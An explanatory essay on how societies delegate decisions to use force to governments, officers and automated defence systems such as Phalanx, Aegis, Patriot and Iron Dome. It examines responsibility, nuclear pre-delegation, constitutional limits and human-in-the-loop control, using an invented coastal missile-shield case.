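# Delegating collective defence to automated systems, and who is responsible

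## What it means to delegate a defence decision

Collective defence is the defence of a whole society, or of allied societies together, by means their members decide on together. Hardly anyone in a modern state decides personally whether to respond to an attack. Voters elect a government, the government directs the armed forces, and officers write rules for their crews. Some of those rules are now programmed into automatic defence systems, machines that detect an incoming missile or aircraft and fire without waiting for a new human order. This chain of delegation raises old questions of political philosophy and law about who may hand a decision to whom and who is responsible for the result. It also raises a newer question about what changes when no person takes the last step.

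"Collective defence" can mean a single society defending itself through common institutions or several states defending one another. Lawyers use "collective" only for the second. Article 51 of the Charter of the United Nations preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" of a member state that suffers an armed attack. A state fighting alone acts in individual self-defence, whatever its population. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

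Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the best-known pact of mutual defence, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the European negotiators wanted a guarantee that American forces would deploy automatically, but the United States declined to give one. Each ally therefore must help but chooses how, and its help may stop short of force. The attacked state must first ask for help or consent to it. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their council met within a day but did not conclude that Article 5 applied until 2 October, after it had heard the results of the investigation. Two days later it agreed on eight measures of support. The allies thus took about three weeks to agree on a response, whereas an automatic defence system may have only seconds.

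### Deciding to fight and deciding to fire

A resort-to-force decision is about whether a state uses force against another at all, while an engagement decision is about whether to fire at a particular target. In the usual picture, a president or cabinet decides to fight after weighing intelligence, law and politics, and pilots and gunners decide when to fire once the conflict is under way. The UN Charter governs the resort to force, and international humanitarian law governs the fighting itself. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, call this the difference between the war-room and the battlefield. They complain that diplomats negotiating over military AI have focused almost entirely on the battlefield.

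They describe two ways AI could enter the war-room. In automated self-defence, a system chooses and carries out a response, so the start of a war could be "effectively delegated to a machine". With a decision-support system, the machine provides predictions or recommendations, and people make the final decision. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, make a similar distinction between algorithms that make a decision and algorithms that inform one, and they consider the second kind far less radical.

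In practice, the distinction between a system that advises and one that decides is less clear than it looks, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Erskine (2025), in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, warns that this habit makes officials less likely to use or maintain their own judgement. A minister who approves every recommendation within seconds is still formally the decision-maker, but contributes very little to the decision.

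Automated self-defence can also merge the decision to fight with the decision to fire. Shooting down an enemy missile during a war is only an engagement, because the state has already resorted to force, but a shot at a foreign patrol in peacetime may be the first act of a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical case on the border between Estonia and Russia, where each side's patrol has an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires a rifle, and the Russian robot registers the shots. If the robot shoots back, Russia has used force against Estonia, although nobody in Moscow has considered whether to do so. Deeks and colleagues argue that when both sides have automatic self-defence, two states may be in an armed conflict before either knows it. Scholars call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict grows without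 any government deciding that it should.

In such cases, a person still makes the political judgement, but earlier and often at a lower rank. Deeks and colleagues discuss automatic defence against cyber attacks, for which programmers would have to build in tests for whether an incoming operation amounts to an armed attack and whether a counter-attack is necessary and proportionate. Governments and their lawyers otherwise argue over these questions case by case, and often disagree.

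### An invented case: the coastal shield

In an invented case, a small coastal state fears a sudden missile attack from across a narrow sea, and its seven-member cabinet votes to approve a missile shield. Air-defence officers set the rules for firing. At the highest alert level, the shield may fire at any object that flies towards the coast below a certain height and above a certain speed and does not answer an electronic identification query. A private company builds the radar, software and launchers. Each night one operator sits at a console and has about fifteen seconds to press a button that stops a launch.

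One night, during a political crisis, an airliner from the neighbouring state loses cabin pressure and descends steeply towards the coast. Its transponder has failed, so it does not answer identification queries. The operator sees a track that meets every one of the officers' conditions and does not press the button. The shield fires, and everyone aboard dies.

The cabinet voted for protection against missiles, the officers described what a missile looks like on radar, and the company built a system based on that description. Nobody decided to shoot at an airliner. But the neighbouring government sees a hostile state destroy one of its aircraft during a crisis, and may well conclude that a war has begun.

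### Principal, agent and the power to revoke

Delegation means giving someone or something else the power to make a decision within set limits, while keeping the power to take it back. The principal holds the decision to begin with, and the agent acts for the principal. The agent must have some discretion, meaning that the principal has left something open for the agent to settle. Without it, the agent is only a messenger. If the principal cannot revoke the arrangement, it is more accurate to call it a transfer or an abdication.

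The cabinet in the invented case delegates to the officers, who could have chosen stricter or looser conditions. The company also has discretion, probably more than anyone meant to give it. Its engineers decide how the radar distinguishes real tracks from noise, and how long the software waits for an answer to the identification query before it treats silence as hostile. These technical settings matter as much to the airliner's safety as anything the cabinet voted on.

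It is harder to say whether the shield itself is an agent in this sense. Delegating differs from using a tool, where the user makes the decision and the tool only carries it out, as when a soldier picks a target and aims a rifle. In a practical sense the officers delegated the engagement decision, because they relied on the shield to sort targets from everything else in the sky, and no person did that sorting on the night. One could argue that the shield was still a tool, since the officers had fixed the three conditions it applied and left nothing else to decide. But they set those conditions for a class of cases, without examining this one. A human gunner with the same three conditions might have noticed that the aircraft had been following a civil air route, and held fire.

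A state can delegate a defence decision to a machine in the practical sense and still keep all of the responsibility for it. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, holds that present machines are tools of the people and states that employ them, because they lack a moral agent's capacities to understand an action and its likely outcomes, weigh the reasons for it, and act on that reflection. Erskine treats this as a judgement to revisit as the technology develops. Moral agency, on this account, depends on reflection rather than skill, so a machine could outperform any human gunner and still not be a moral agent. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, likewise treats today's systems as tools, even when the operator only switches them on.

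Deeks (2024) argues in *Delegating war initiation to machines* that a state should check its domestic law before giving a system significant freedom to start hostilities, since the law may limit what a leader can delegate. In one of the policy briefs that Erskine collected for the Australian government, Deeks advises defence officials to press senior leaders for clear instructions on when such delegation is proper and under what standards.

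Of the three parts, the power to revoke is the easiest to lose without anyone noticing. The cabinet can cancel the shield at its next meeting, but that does not protect an aircraft already in range. The operator can stop a single launch, but only within fifteen seconds and on the evidence of one screen. Revoking is harder still under pre-delegation, which is authority given in advance to use force if the usual decision-maker cannot act in time. The principal is therefore least able to withdraw that authority when the agent uses it.

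### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers and officials use three similar words for machines that act without step-by-step control. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, "automatic" usually means a simple, mechanical response to the surroundings, like a tripwire's. "Automated" tends to describe a system that follows a longer set of fixed rules, like the shield, and "autonomous" one that pursues a goal by means its makers did not specify. The words mark points on a scale of complexity, and CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, warns that no clear boundaries separate them.

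A machine's complexity is a poor guide to how much control people keep over it. A crude device may fire with nobody watching, and a very sophisticated one may wait for permission every time, so CNAS treats the human's place in the "loop" of detecting, choosing and firing separately from complexity. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the shot. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

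The coastal shield has a human on the loop, which means it fires unless the operator presses a button to stop it. If the officers had required the operator to press a button to fire, the operator would have been in the loop, and a moment's hesitation would have saved the airliner, though the same hesitation against a real missile might have let it destroy a town.

Even specialists use these terms differently. CNAS calls a system semi-autonomous when the human is in the loop, whereas *Warfare* uses the same word for systems with a human on the loop. *Warfare* also classes an automatic sentry gun as out of the loop, even though its commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and a person can hardly keep pace with it. Under the CNAS definitions, a gun with a working off switch is only supervised. The disagreement is over whether a power to intervene still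 counts when there is almost no time to use it. To judge responsibility, it helps to ask what a person could actually have done between the machine's selection of a target and the shot.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. American policy defines these weapons by the operator's role and largely disregards how advanced the technology is. When the policy first appeared in November 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its central definition was a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The policy's wording is under revision.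 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for the airliner may mean any of four things. One is causal responsibility, which concerns what brought about the deaths. The cabinet's vote, the officers' conditions, the company's software, the operator's inaction and the failed device on the aircraft all contributed. Machines and storms can also be causally responsible for a death, so this kind of responsibility does not imply blame.

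Moral responsibility is narrower, since only a moral agent can bear it. Erskine separates the duties an agent has before acting from the blame that may follow, and adds that blame requires both the ability and the freedom to have acted otherwise. The operator had a button, but with fifteen seconds and a misleading screen, the operator may have had little freedom to act otherwise. On Erskine's view, organisations can also be moral agents. A cabinet or a state that forms judgements and acts on them as a body is a group agent, and people may blame it as a body. When many people each contributed a little to a harm, it is difficult to find who is responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. They speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

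Legal responsibility depends on rules, and someone can be legally responsible without being to blame, or the reverse. A criminal court generally looks for a guilty mind, and may find that nobody in the shield example had one. The neighbouring state could still bring a claim under the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is responsible for a wrongful act and what it then owes. The outcome would depend largely on the standard of care, meaning how much effort to avoid a mistake the law requires before it excuses one.

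Lastly, states have a duty to explain and justify their actions to those entitled to ask, even when they have acted lawfully. Under Article 51, a state that uses force in self-defence must report its measures to the Security Council immediately. Erskine and Miller see a particular danger in machine-learning systems, whose workings are often opaque, because a government may be unable to explain its own resort to force. The invented shield follows three written conditions, so its government can at least explain why it fired, but the families of the passengers will also want a justification.

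The case leaves three questions open. Do real states already delegate defence decisions to officers and machines in this way, and if so, how far? When such a defence kills the wrong people, who is responsible, and in which of the four senses? What risks do automatic defences create for everyone else, including people in countries that never voted for a shield?

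## How a society passes the decision to use force to its armed forces

States delegate defence decisions at every level of government. Citizens delegate first, by electing people who may later have to choose whether to fight. Voters cannot know which wars will come up, and they cannot change their choice until the next election, which is too late to affect a crisis that lasts a week.

### From parliament to the crew

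Constitutions differ most in how the decision passes between legislature and executive. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) cites legal scholar Tom Ginsburg's review of 745 constitutions that came into force after 1789. Since the early nineteenth century, their drafters have tended to give the executive the power to resort to force and let the legislature approve or reject the decision afterwards. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands require their parliaments' consent beforehand. In France, the government must tell the National Assembly within three days of an intervention, and needs its approval only if the operation lasts more than four months. The British government accepted in 2011 that the House of Commons should normally debate a deployment first. The Commons voted down military action in Syria in 2013, but in 2018 the government bombed Syrian chemical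 weapons sites without first asking the Commons.

Most systems that require consent beforehand make an exception for sudden attacks. Under the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015), the government may order a deployment by itself when danger is imminent. It must then immediately inform the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and must withdraw the troops if the Bundestag asks.

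Legislatures often find it hard to recall troops once they have been sent. Deeks compares sending them to a one-way ratchet, because a vote to bring them home can look unpatriotic or weak. The American record partly supports this. Under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed after the Vietnam War, the president must halt "hostilities" within sixty days unless Congress has approved them. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) reports that NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted seventy-eight days. A resolution to authorise the campaign failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie, but the campaign's opponents did not have the votes to condemn it either. Government lawyers later argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it. The chapter argues that unmanned weapons give the president still more power relative to Congress,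 because the president's lawyers can claim that an operation with few American casualties hardly counts as war.

Allies that promise to defend one another still decide individually whether to use force. Under Article 5, each NATO member takes "such action as it deems necessary", so an attack on one ally calls for up to 32 national decisions. Missile defence doesn't leave time for this. A ballistic missile may take only minutes to reach a European city, so the allies have to agree on the command arrangements and the rules for firing beforehand. Each government in effect makes part of its decision before knowing who will launch the missile or what the crisis will be about.

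Armed forces pass the decision down through rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against whom commanders may use force. Commanders can add stricter rules before passing the orders to crews. A government can cancel its rules of engagement with a single message if it arrives before the shot is fired.

Some discretion also goes to companies. Contractors help to operate American drones and analyse the footage, according to the 2018 chapter. The air force says they do not choose targets, but the chapter warns that analysis "can often shade into decision-making". In the policy briefs that Erskine collected, Deeks advises defence officials to use their contracts to get clear information about the data, training and known limits of any AI system they buy; without it, a government may not know what it has delegated.

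### What a government gains and gives up

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the American political scientist Peter Feaver gave one of the best-known accounts of why governments accept this arrangement and what risks it carries. He applied principal-agent theory, which economists use to study relationships such as the one between shareholders and managers. The civilian government is the principal and the armed forces are its agent. Officers know more than ministers about weapons and battle, and they are on the spot, so the government gains skill and speed by leaving matters to them. But it cannot see everything they do, and their aims may differ from its own.

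Feaver says the armed forces are "working" when they do what the civilians asked, and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences. Even an energetic officer can shirk, for instance by escalating a fight that the cabinet wanted to keep small. Whether officers work depends partly on how far their preferences differ from the government's and partly on the punishment they expect. The expected punishment is roughly the chance that the government finds out, multiplied by the chance that it then acts and by the severity of the penalty. A government can improve its chances of finding out by demanding more reports or writing tighter rules of engagement. But close monitoring takes time and sacrifices some of the speed and skill that made delegation attractive.

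Nuclear weapons make this trade much harsher. In an earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give a valid order, and never to go off without one. Codes that only the president can release help prevent a launch without a valid order, but they may also prevent any reply if an enemy kills the president first. Giving officers authority in advance makes a reply more certain, but also makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

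### Nuclear authority given in advance

President Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, traces the practice to the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved using the weapons to defend American territory against air attack. A broader authorisation followed in May 1957, and detailed instructions in late 1959.

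The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces the orders the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. A commander could act alone only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. Each commander had to guard against assuming this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority was supposed to lapse as soon as the president could be reached again.

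Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority might be delegated. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". That December he insisted that the senior commanders get his specific approval before passing it on, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe.

The limits also became stricter as the possible consequences grew. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting anyone only against military targets at sea or high in the atmosphere, such as incoming bombers. Eisenhower thought this "a very much less serious matter" than a strike near cities. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States, the head of Strategic Air Command had to make every effort to reach the president, and could order an attack on Soviet territory only if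 that failed. If the Soviets attacked only American forces abroad, a commander who could not reach the president could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against the Soviet Union.

Those conditions still left the commanders a great deal of discretion. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between a nuclear and a conventional attack on forces overseas. So if Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Whether the decision could be revoked would have depended on the weapon. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* includes an instruction to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, but nobody could have recalled a ballistic missile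 after launch.

The public, at the top of the chain, did not know that these instructions existed. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read them. Kennedy tacitly kept them, and Johnson approved nearly identical ones in March 1964. During that year's election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Johnson's adviser urged him to correct the denial, but he never did. Voters therefore chose a president after one candidate had misinformed them about who could start a nuclear war. Scholars first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s, and the government did not release documents until 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said that some elements of pre-delegation still existed then.

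On taking office, each British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four nuclear missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the British government. The crews lock these "letters of last resort" in a safe, and a commander opens the letter only after concluding that such an attack has happened. By most accounts, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

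How much a letter delegates depends on which of these instructions the prime minister chose. An order to retaliate or to hold fire leaves the commander to judge only whether the government is gone, whereas "use your own judgement" hands over the whole decision. The prime minister can replace the letter before it takes effect, but afterwards the person who could have withdrawn it is presumably dead. Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, allowed for the possibility that contact with a president might be restored.

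### Who may lawfully hand the decision on

Unlike Eisenhower, the German government had to defend its arrangements in court, though they delegated much less. Its Aviation Security Act, which covered aircraft that someone might use as a weapon, let the defence minister order a military deployment in urgent cases affecting more than one federal state. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) reports that the judges struck down this power. Article 35 of the German constitution gives the decision to the federal government, meaning the chancellor and ministers acting together, even in an emergency.

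A year earlier, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) had explained that those who hold a power under the constitution generally may not waive it or pass it on as they please. Public offices hold their powers on other people's behalf, so they lack the freedom a person normally has to give up a right. The judges noted that several other articles name a substitute who can act when time is short. Since Article 35 names none, neither the cabinet nor parliament could create one by ordinary law.

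Requiring the whole cabinet to decide could delay a response too long, because an airliner can cross Germany in about an hour and a cabinet may need longer than that to convene. The court accepted this delay even though only limited powers were at stake. In 2006 it had struck down the power to use armed force directly against an aircraft, which left the powers to divert a plane, force it to land, threaten it or fire warning shots. The ruling does not govern a military attack from abroad, and the judges did not consider machines. But if a cabinet may not delegate such a decision to one of its own members, its lawyers would find it difficult to argue that it could delegate it to a computer.

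American law is much less settled. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, a UVA Law interview about the 2024 article on delegating war initiation, Deeks describes automated self-defence as a possible next step in a long line of presidential delegations. Eisenhower gave nuclear authority to seven military officials, and recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without seeking their approval each time. Deeks worries that such delegations weaken civilian command, that the agent may not act as the president intended, and that outsiders may be unable to tell who made a decision. The interview leaves open whether all these delegations are constitutional and whether Congress may limit them or at least require the president to report them. Deeks urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight, but does not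 claim that handing war initiation to a machine is always unlawful.

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning, the firing of nuclear missiles on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. A district court dismissed the case in 1984 as a political question, and Johnson appealed. The transcript of the hearing in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), records two constitutional arguments. The first was that a peacetime launch based on electronic signals would start a war that only Congress may declare. The second was that the president would be handing the power to wage war to a computer and giving up the discretion that the constitution requires him to exercise. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, told the judges that Congress could cure the first defect by giving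 its approval, but not the second.

Brisson cited a Senate report on false alerts, which counted 3,703 routine conferences over eighteen months that were called because sensor signals suggested a possible missile. She also agreed that the claim covered only missiles that would strike another country, not interceptors. The suit would therefore not have covered an automatic shield like the one in the invented case.

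The government's lawyer, John Penrose, answered that a missile from a submarine off the coast could hit Washington in three minutes. He argued that, under Johnson's theory, the constitution would prevent the president and Congress from preparing any reply. He added that Congress had approved the capability, if it existed, by funding it. One judge objected that paying for something is not the same as approving it. A judge also stated the theory more sharply than Brisson had, describing the possibility of "an act of war by this country without any decision being made by anyone". On that view, adopting the system is a conditional decision to fight, made in advance, so Congress ought to vote when the system is adopted.

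The court never ruled on this. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reports that the judges upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts do not give advisory opinions. Secrecy made the delegation hard to challenge, because a citizen would need proof of the procedures to bring a case, and such procedures are among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

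### Automatic cyber defence and the legislature

Cyberattacks leave even less time for consultation than missiles do. Deeks's 2020 article describes Tutelage, an American system that inspects three million packets of data per second to block attacks on an unclassified Defense Department network. The National Security Agency has reportedly developed, or tried to develop, a system that would also launch counter-attacks by itself. Blocking an attack harms nobody abroad, but a counter-attack that damages another country's equipment could start a conflict.

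Congress has already given some authority in advance. Under a 2018 law, if the president and the defense secretary determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyber attacks, they may authorise proportional action in foreign cyberspace. The secretary must report each operation to congressional committees within forty-eight hours. If the response were automatic, Congress might not receive the report until two days after an exchange that lasted seconds.

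Deeks expects autonomous systems to weaken legislatures. Members may not know that a system exists, or may not understand it. Congress spent months trying to see a classified policy on how officials approve offensive cyber operations, and other parliaments have fewer staff and less leverage. Members would also have fewer chances to object before force is used, and would find it harder to work out afterwards what went wrong. Inside the government, foreign and justice ministries could lose influence to the defence ministry, which runs and configures the system.

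Deeks proposes holding the debate before an attack. Legislatures would acquire technical expertise and set limits by law, and civilian officials from several departments would help write the rules under which a system may act. This seems right, since nobody can debate a reply that takes a fraction of a second. But legislators would be voting on types of attack before they know the state of relations with the country that later launches one.

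### The drones over Langley

A society can also delegate too little. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an air force and army base in Virginia, on seventeen consecutive nights. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that the base detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and that no one had the authority to act. The local congressman later told a hearing that base officials were not given permission to respond (The War Zone, *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border*). CBS News reports that the air force moved some of the F-22 fighters stationed there to another base to protect them.

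Equipment to bring down drones exists, but American law restricts its use near domestic bases, while crews overseas have more leeway, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones over US military base had to be from nation-state actors*. In February 2025 General Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of North America, told senators that only about half of bases had the power to act against drones and asked for all of them to have it, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Power to Shoot Down Drones Over Bases Urged by US General* (2025). Drones had been detected 350 times at 100 installations the year before. Two months after Guillot's testimony, a senior officer on the Joint Staff told the House that the military still could not adequately defend its bases at home, though officials hoped a new standard procedure and wider authority would help, Defense One (2025) reported.

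Legislators had reasons to keep the power narrow. Civilians fly drones and light aircraft near American bases, and anything a crew shoots down could hit people on the ground. The Langley drones are not known to have damaged anything, so holding fire may have done little harm. But the commanders held fire because they had no authority to decide otherwise, and they would have done the same if the drones had been armed.

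Neither better weapons nor automation would have solved this, because a machine at Langley would have needed the same permission. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise the same issue about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield with interceptors in orbit. In September 2026 its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said that it could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme, but they ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns which signals trigger the shift. They have found no contract yet for the rules that connect sensors to interceptors. Whoever controls the shift to more automation holds much of the power that the president and Congress are supposed to share, and that power could end up with an engineer by default.

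### Whether machines add anything new

One could accept all this and still argue that delegating force to machines is nothing new. Societies have always let strangers kill on their behalf. Voters do not know the gunner, the cabinet does not watch the radar, and the gunner, who may be nineteen, fires according to a checklist that other people wrote. If software applies that checklist instead, the same officials have still authorised the same response to the same radar track. Software may even carry out their decisions more faithfully, since it does not panic or seek promotion, and it cannot shirk in Feaver's sense because it has no preferences of its own.

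Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, examines a version of this argument within just war theory, the ethics of when and how to fight. One traditional condition of the theory is that a proper authority, usually a state, must decide to go to war. Phillips imagines a system that detects and destroys a threat without the government's knowledge, and asks who went to war. A defender of the system can answer that the state did, because it authorised the machine in advance. Phillips objects that a society must be able to veto a war fought in its name, since its refusal is good evidence that the war is unjust. In the imagined case, the war would be over before the society heard of it and could veto it.

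The objection is strong, but it applies equally to Eisenhower's commanders, who could have begun a nuclear war before any citizen had a chance to object. The lack of a veto is a problem with any force that is delegated in advance and used quickly, whether a soldier or a machine fires. To show that machines are different, one must identify something that a soldier has and a machine lacks.

People who have been given authority to use force can refuse to use it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45 degrees Celsius, and the men believed that the Americans were trying to kill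 them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and, on this account, had authority to use them without asking the Kremlin. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, judged that the Americans were not attacking and refused to consent, which was enough under Soviet procedures to stop the launch. The surviving officers' recollections differ on some points, including what the submarine's orders allowed, so the story is limited evidence. It still shows how one person could prevent a pre-delegated attack by doubting that its conditions were met.

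Soldiers can refuse orders, but armies work hard to remove this discretion. Recruits drill until they obey without hesitation, and a soldier who refuses an order risks prison. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him. If a launch officer's job is to turn a key on command, the officer's conscience adds little to the safety of the system, and replacing the officer with a switch changes less than it seems to.

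That reply works well for direct orders, which armed forces do train people not to second-guess, but less well for authority given in advance. Arkhipov had no order to disobey. He had to judge whether the submarine was under attack, a question of fact that discipline could not settle. Eisenhower's instructions likewise relied on officers to tell a real attack from a false one. A machine checks whether the signals match the description it was given, but it cannot check whether that description fits the situation unless someone has built in that test. So a state loses most by automating decisions that relied on a person's judgement, and little by automating those where the person only had to press a button.

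Human judgement can also cause a false alarm, as when a frightened officer sees an attack where a machine would correctly detect none. The B-59 was safer because the procedure required a second person's agreement. Designers can build a similar requirement into an automatic system by making it wait for confirmation from a human or an independent sensor, but waiting uses up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

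Unlike machines, officers can also be deterred by punishment. In Feaver's account, they follow the government's wishes partly because they expect to be punished if they do not. A machine with no wishes of its own does not need deterring. It goes wrong by following rules that do not match what the government meant. Any pressure therefore has to fall on the people who wrote, tested and approved those rules, and they may have changed jobs years before the system fires.

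The most distinctive feature of machines may be that copies of the same software make the same mistake. Suppose that ten air-defence crews each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a particular track, independently of one another. The chance that at least one crew errs is nearly 10 per cent, but the chance that all ten err is practically zero. If ten identical machines receive the same data and share one flaw that such a track triggers 1 per cent of the time, the chance of any error is only 1 per cent, but when the error occurs, all ten fire. Real crews share training and doctrine, so their errors are not fully independent, and real machines see slightly different data. Still, automation tends to replace frequent small errors with rare large ones. A government can apologise for one battery's mistake, but a simultaneous volley along a whole coast would look deliberate. Deeks adds that adversaries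 may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders draw up an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system, so that they can delegate to machines without losing human judgement altogether. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment to give or withhold if they can no longer decide. The commander would first work with the system in trials and simulations, slowing fast decisions down until people can follow each step. This would allow deliberation while there is time for it, and the directive would record who had authorised what.

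This would be a clear improvement on settings that nobody senior has read. The comparison with medicine is weaker on two points. A doctor with a directive still looks at the patient and can see when the situation is not the one the patient had in mind, and an automatic system removes that check. A patient also consents only to what happens to his or her own body, whereas the people on an approaching aircraft have not agreed to the use of force against them.

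## How automatic defence systems decide to fire

An automatic defence system goes through several steps before it fires, and people decide part of each step in advance. Four long-serving systems show how people and machines divide the work. Navies put Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, on warships as a last defence against missiles. Aegis, the combat system on larger American warships, connects a powerful radar to several kinds of interceptor missile. Patriot is an army battery that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Israel built Iron Dome mainly to stop short-range rockets.

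### From radar echo to launch

An engagement begins with detection. A radar receives echoes from missiles and aircraft, but also from birds, waves and rain. Engineers decide how strong an echo must be before the software keeps it. If they set this threshold too low, the screen fills with false objects, but if they set it too high, a small missile may not appear until it is very close. Officers choose which part of the sky to search, and the software then accepts or discards thousands of echoes by itself.

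Next, the software joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and direction, and projects the object's path. No crew could do this by hand for dozens of objects at once. The crew sees only the finished tracks, as symbols on a screen, so it has little chance of noticing an error made at this stage.

The software then classifies each track by comparing the object's speed, height and manoeuvres with criteria that people wrote beforehand. Most systems also send an identification query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and crews sometimes load the wrong codes. Phalanx sends no query and classifies an object by its motion, chiefly whether it is fast and heading for the ship, so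 the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of its way or switch off its automatic mode.

If several tracks look hostile, the software ranks them, usually by how soon each could hit something and how much that target matters. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and checks whether that point is inside an area people have chosen to defend. The battery normally does not fire at a rocket heading for open ground.

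Commanders also decide in advance how many interceptors to fire at each target, often two in case one misses, and how many to keep in reserve. The software picks the launcher and the moment of launch. A rule that allows many interceptors per target can empty a battery before the attack ends, and replacements are scarce. In October 2026, Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* included a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025.

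Whether a person takes part in the launch depends on the mode the crew has chosen. Aegis crews write conditional rules, which the navy calls doctrine statements. On the most automatic setting, the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions unless somebody stops it. The manual setting requires a person to act before the ship fires anything. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only intervene. Switching Phalanx to automatic amounts to approving its shots in advance. In most published descriptions of Iron Dome, a soldier gives the final approval within a few seconds.

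Finally, the system assesses whether it has hit the target. Phalanx tracks its own bullets as well as the target, corrects its aim, and keeps firing until the target no longer looks like a threat. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, in automatic mode, locked onto the cloud and fired. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. The gun correctly detected and tracked an object, but its criteria did not distinguish a friendly ship's decoy from a missile.

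### How many seconds a crew has

A sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is close, so a warship's radar may first detect it at about 25 km. The missile covers that distance in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second and so needs 5 seconds to reach that distance. The slower missile reaches the 5 km line after 67 seconds, so the crew has 62 seconds to fire. The faster one reaches it after 22 seconds, so the crew has 17.

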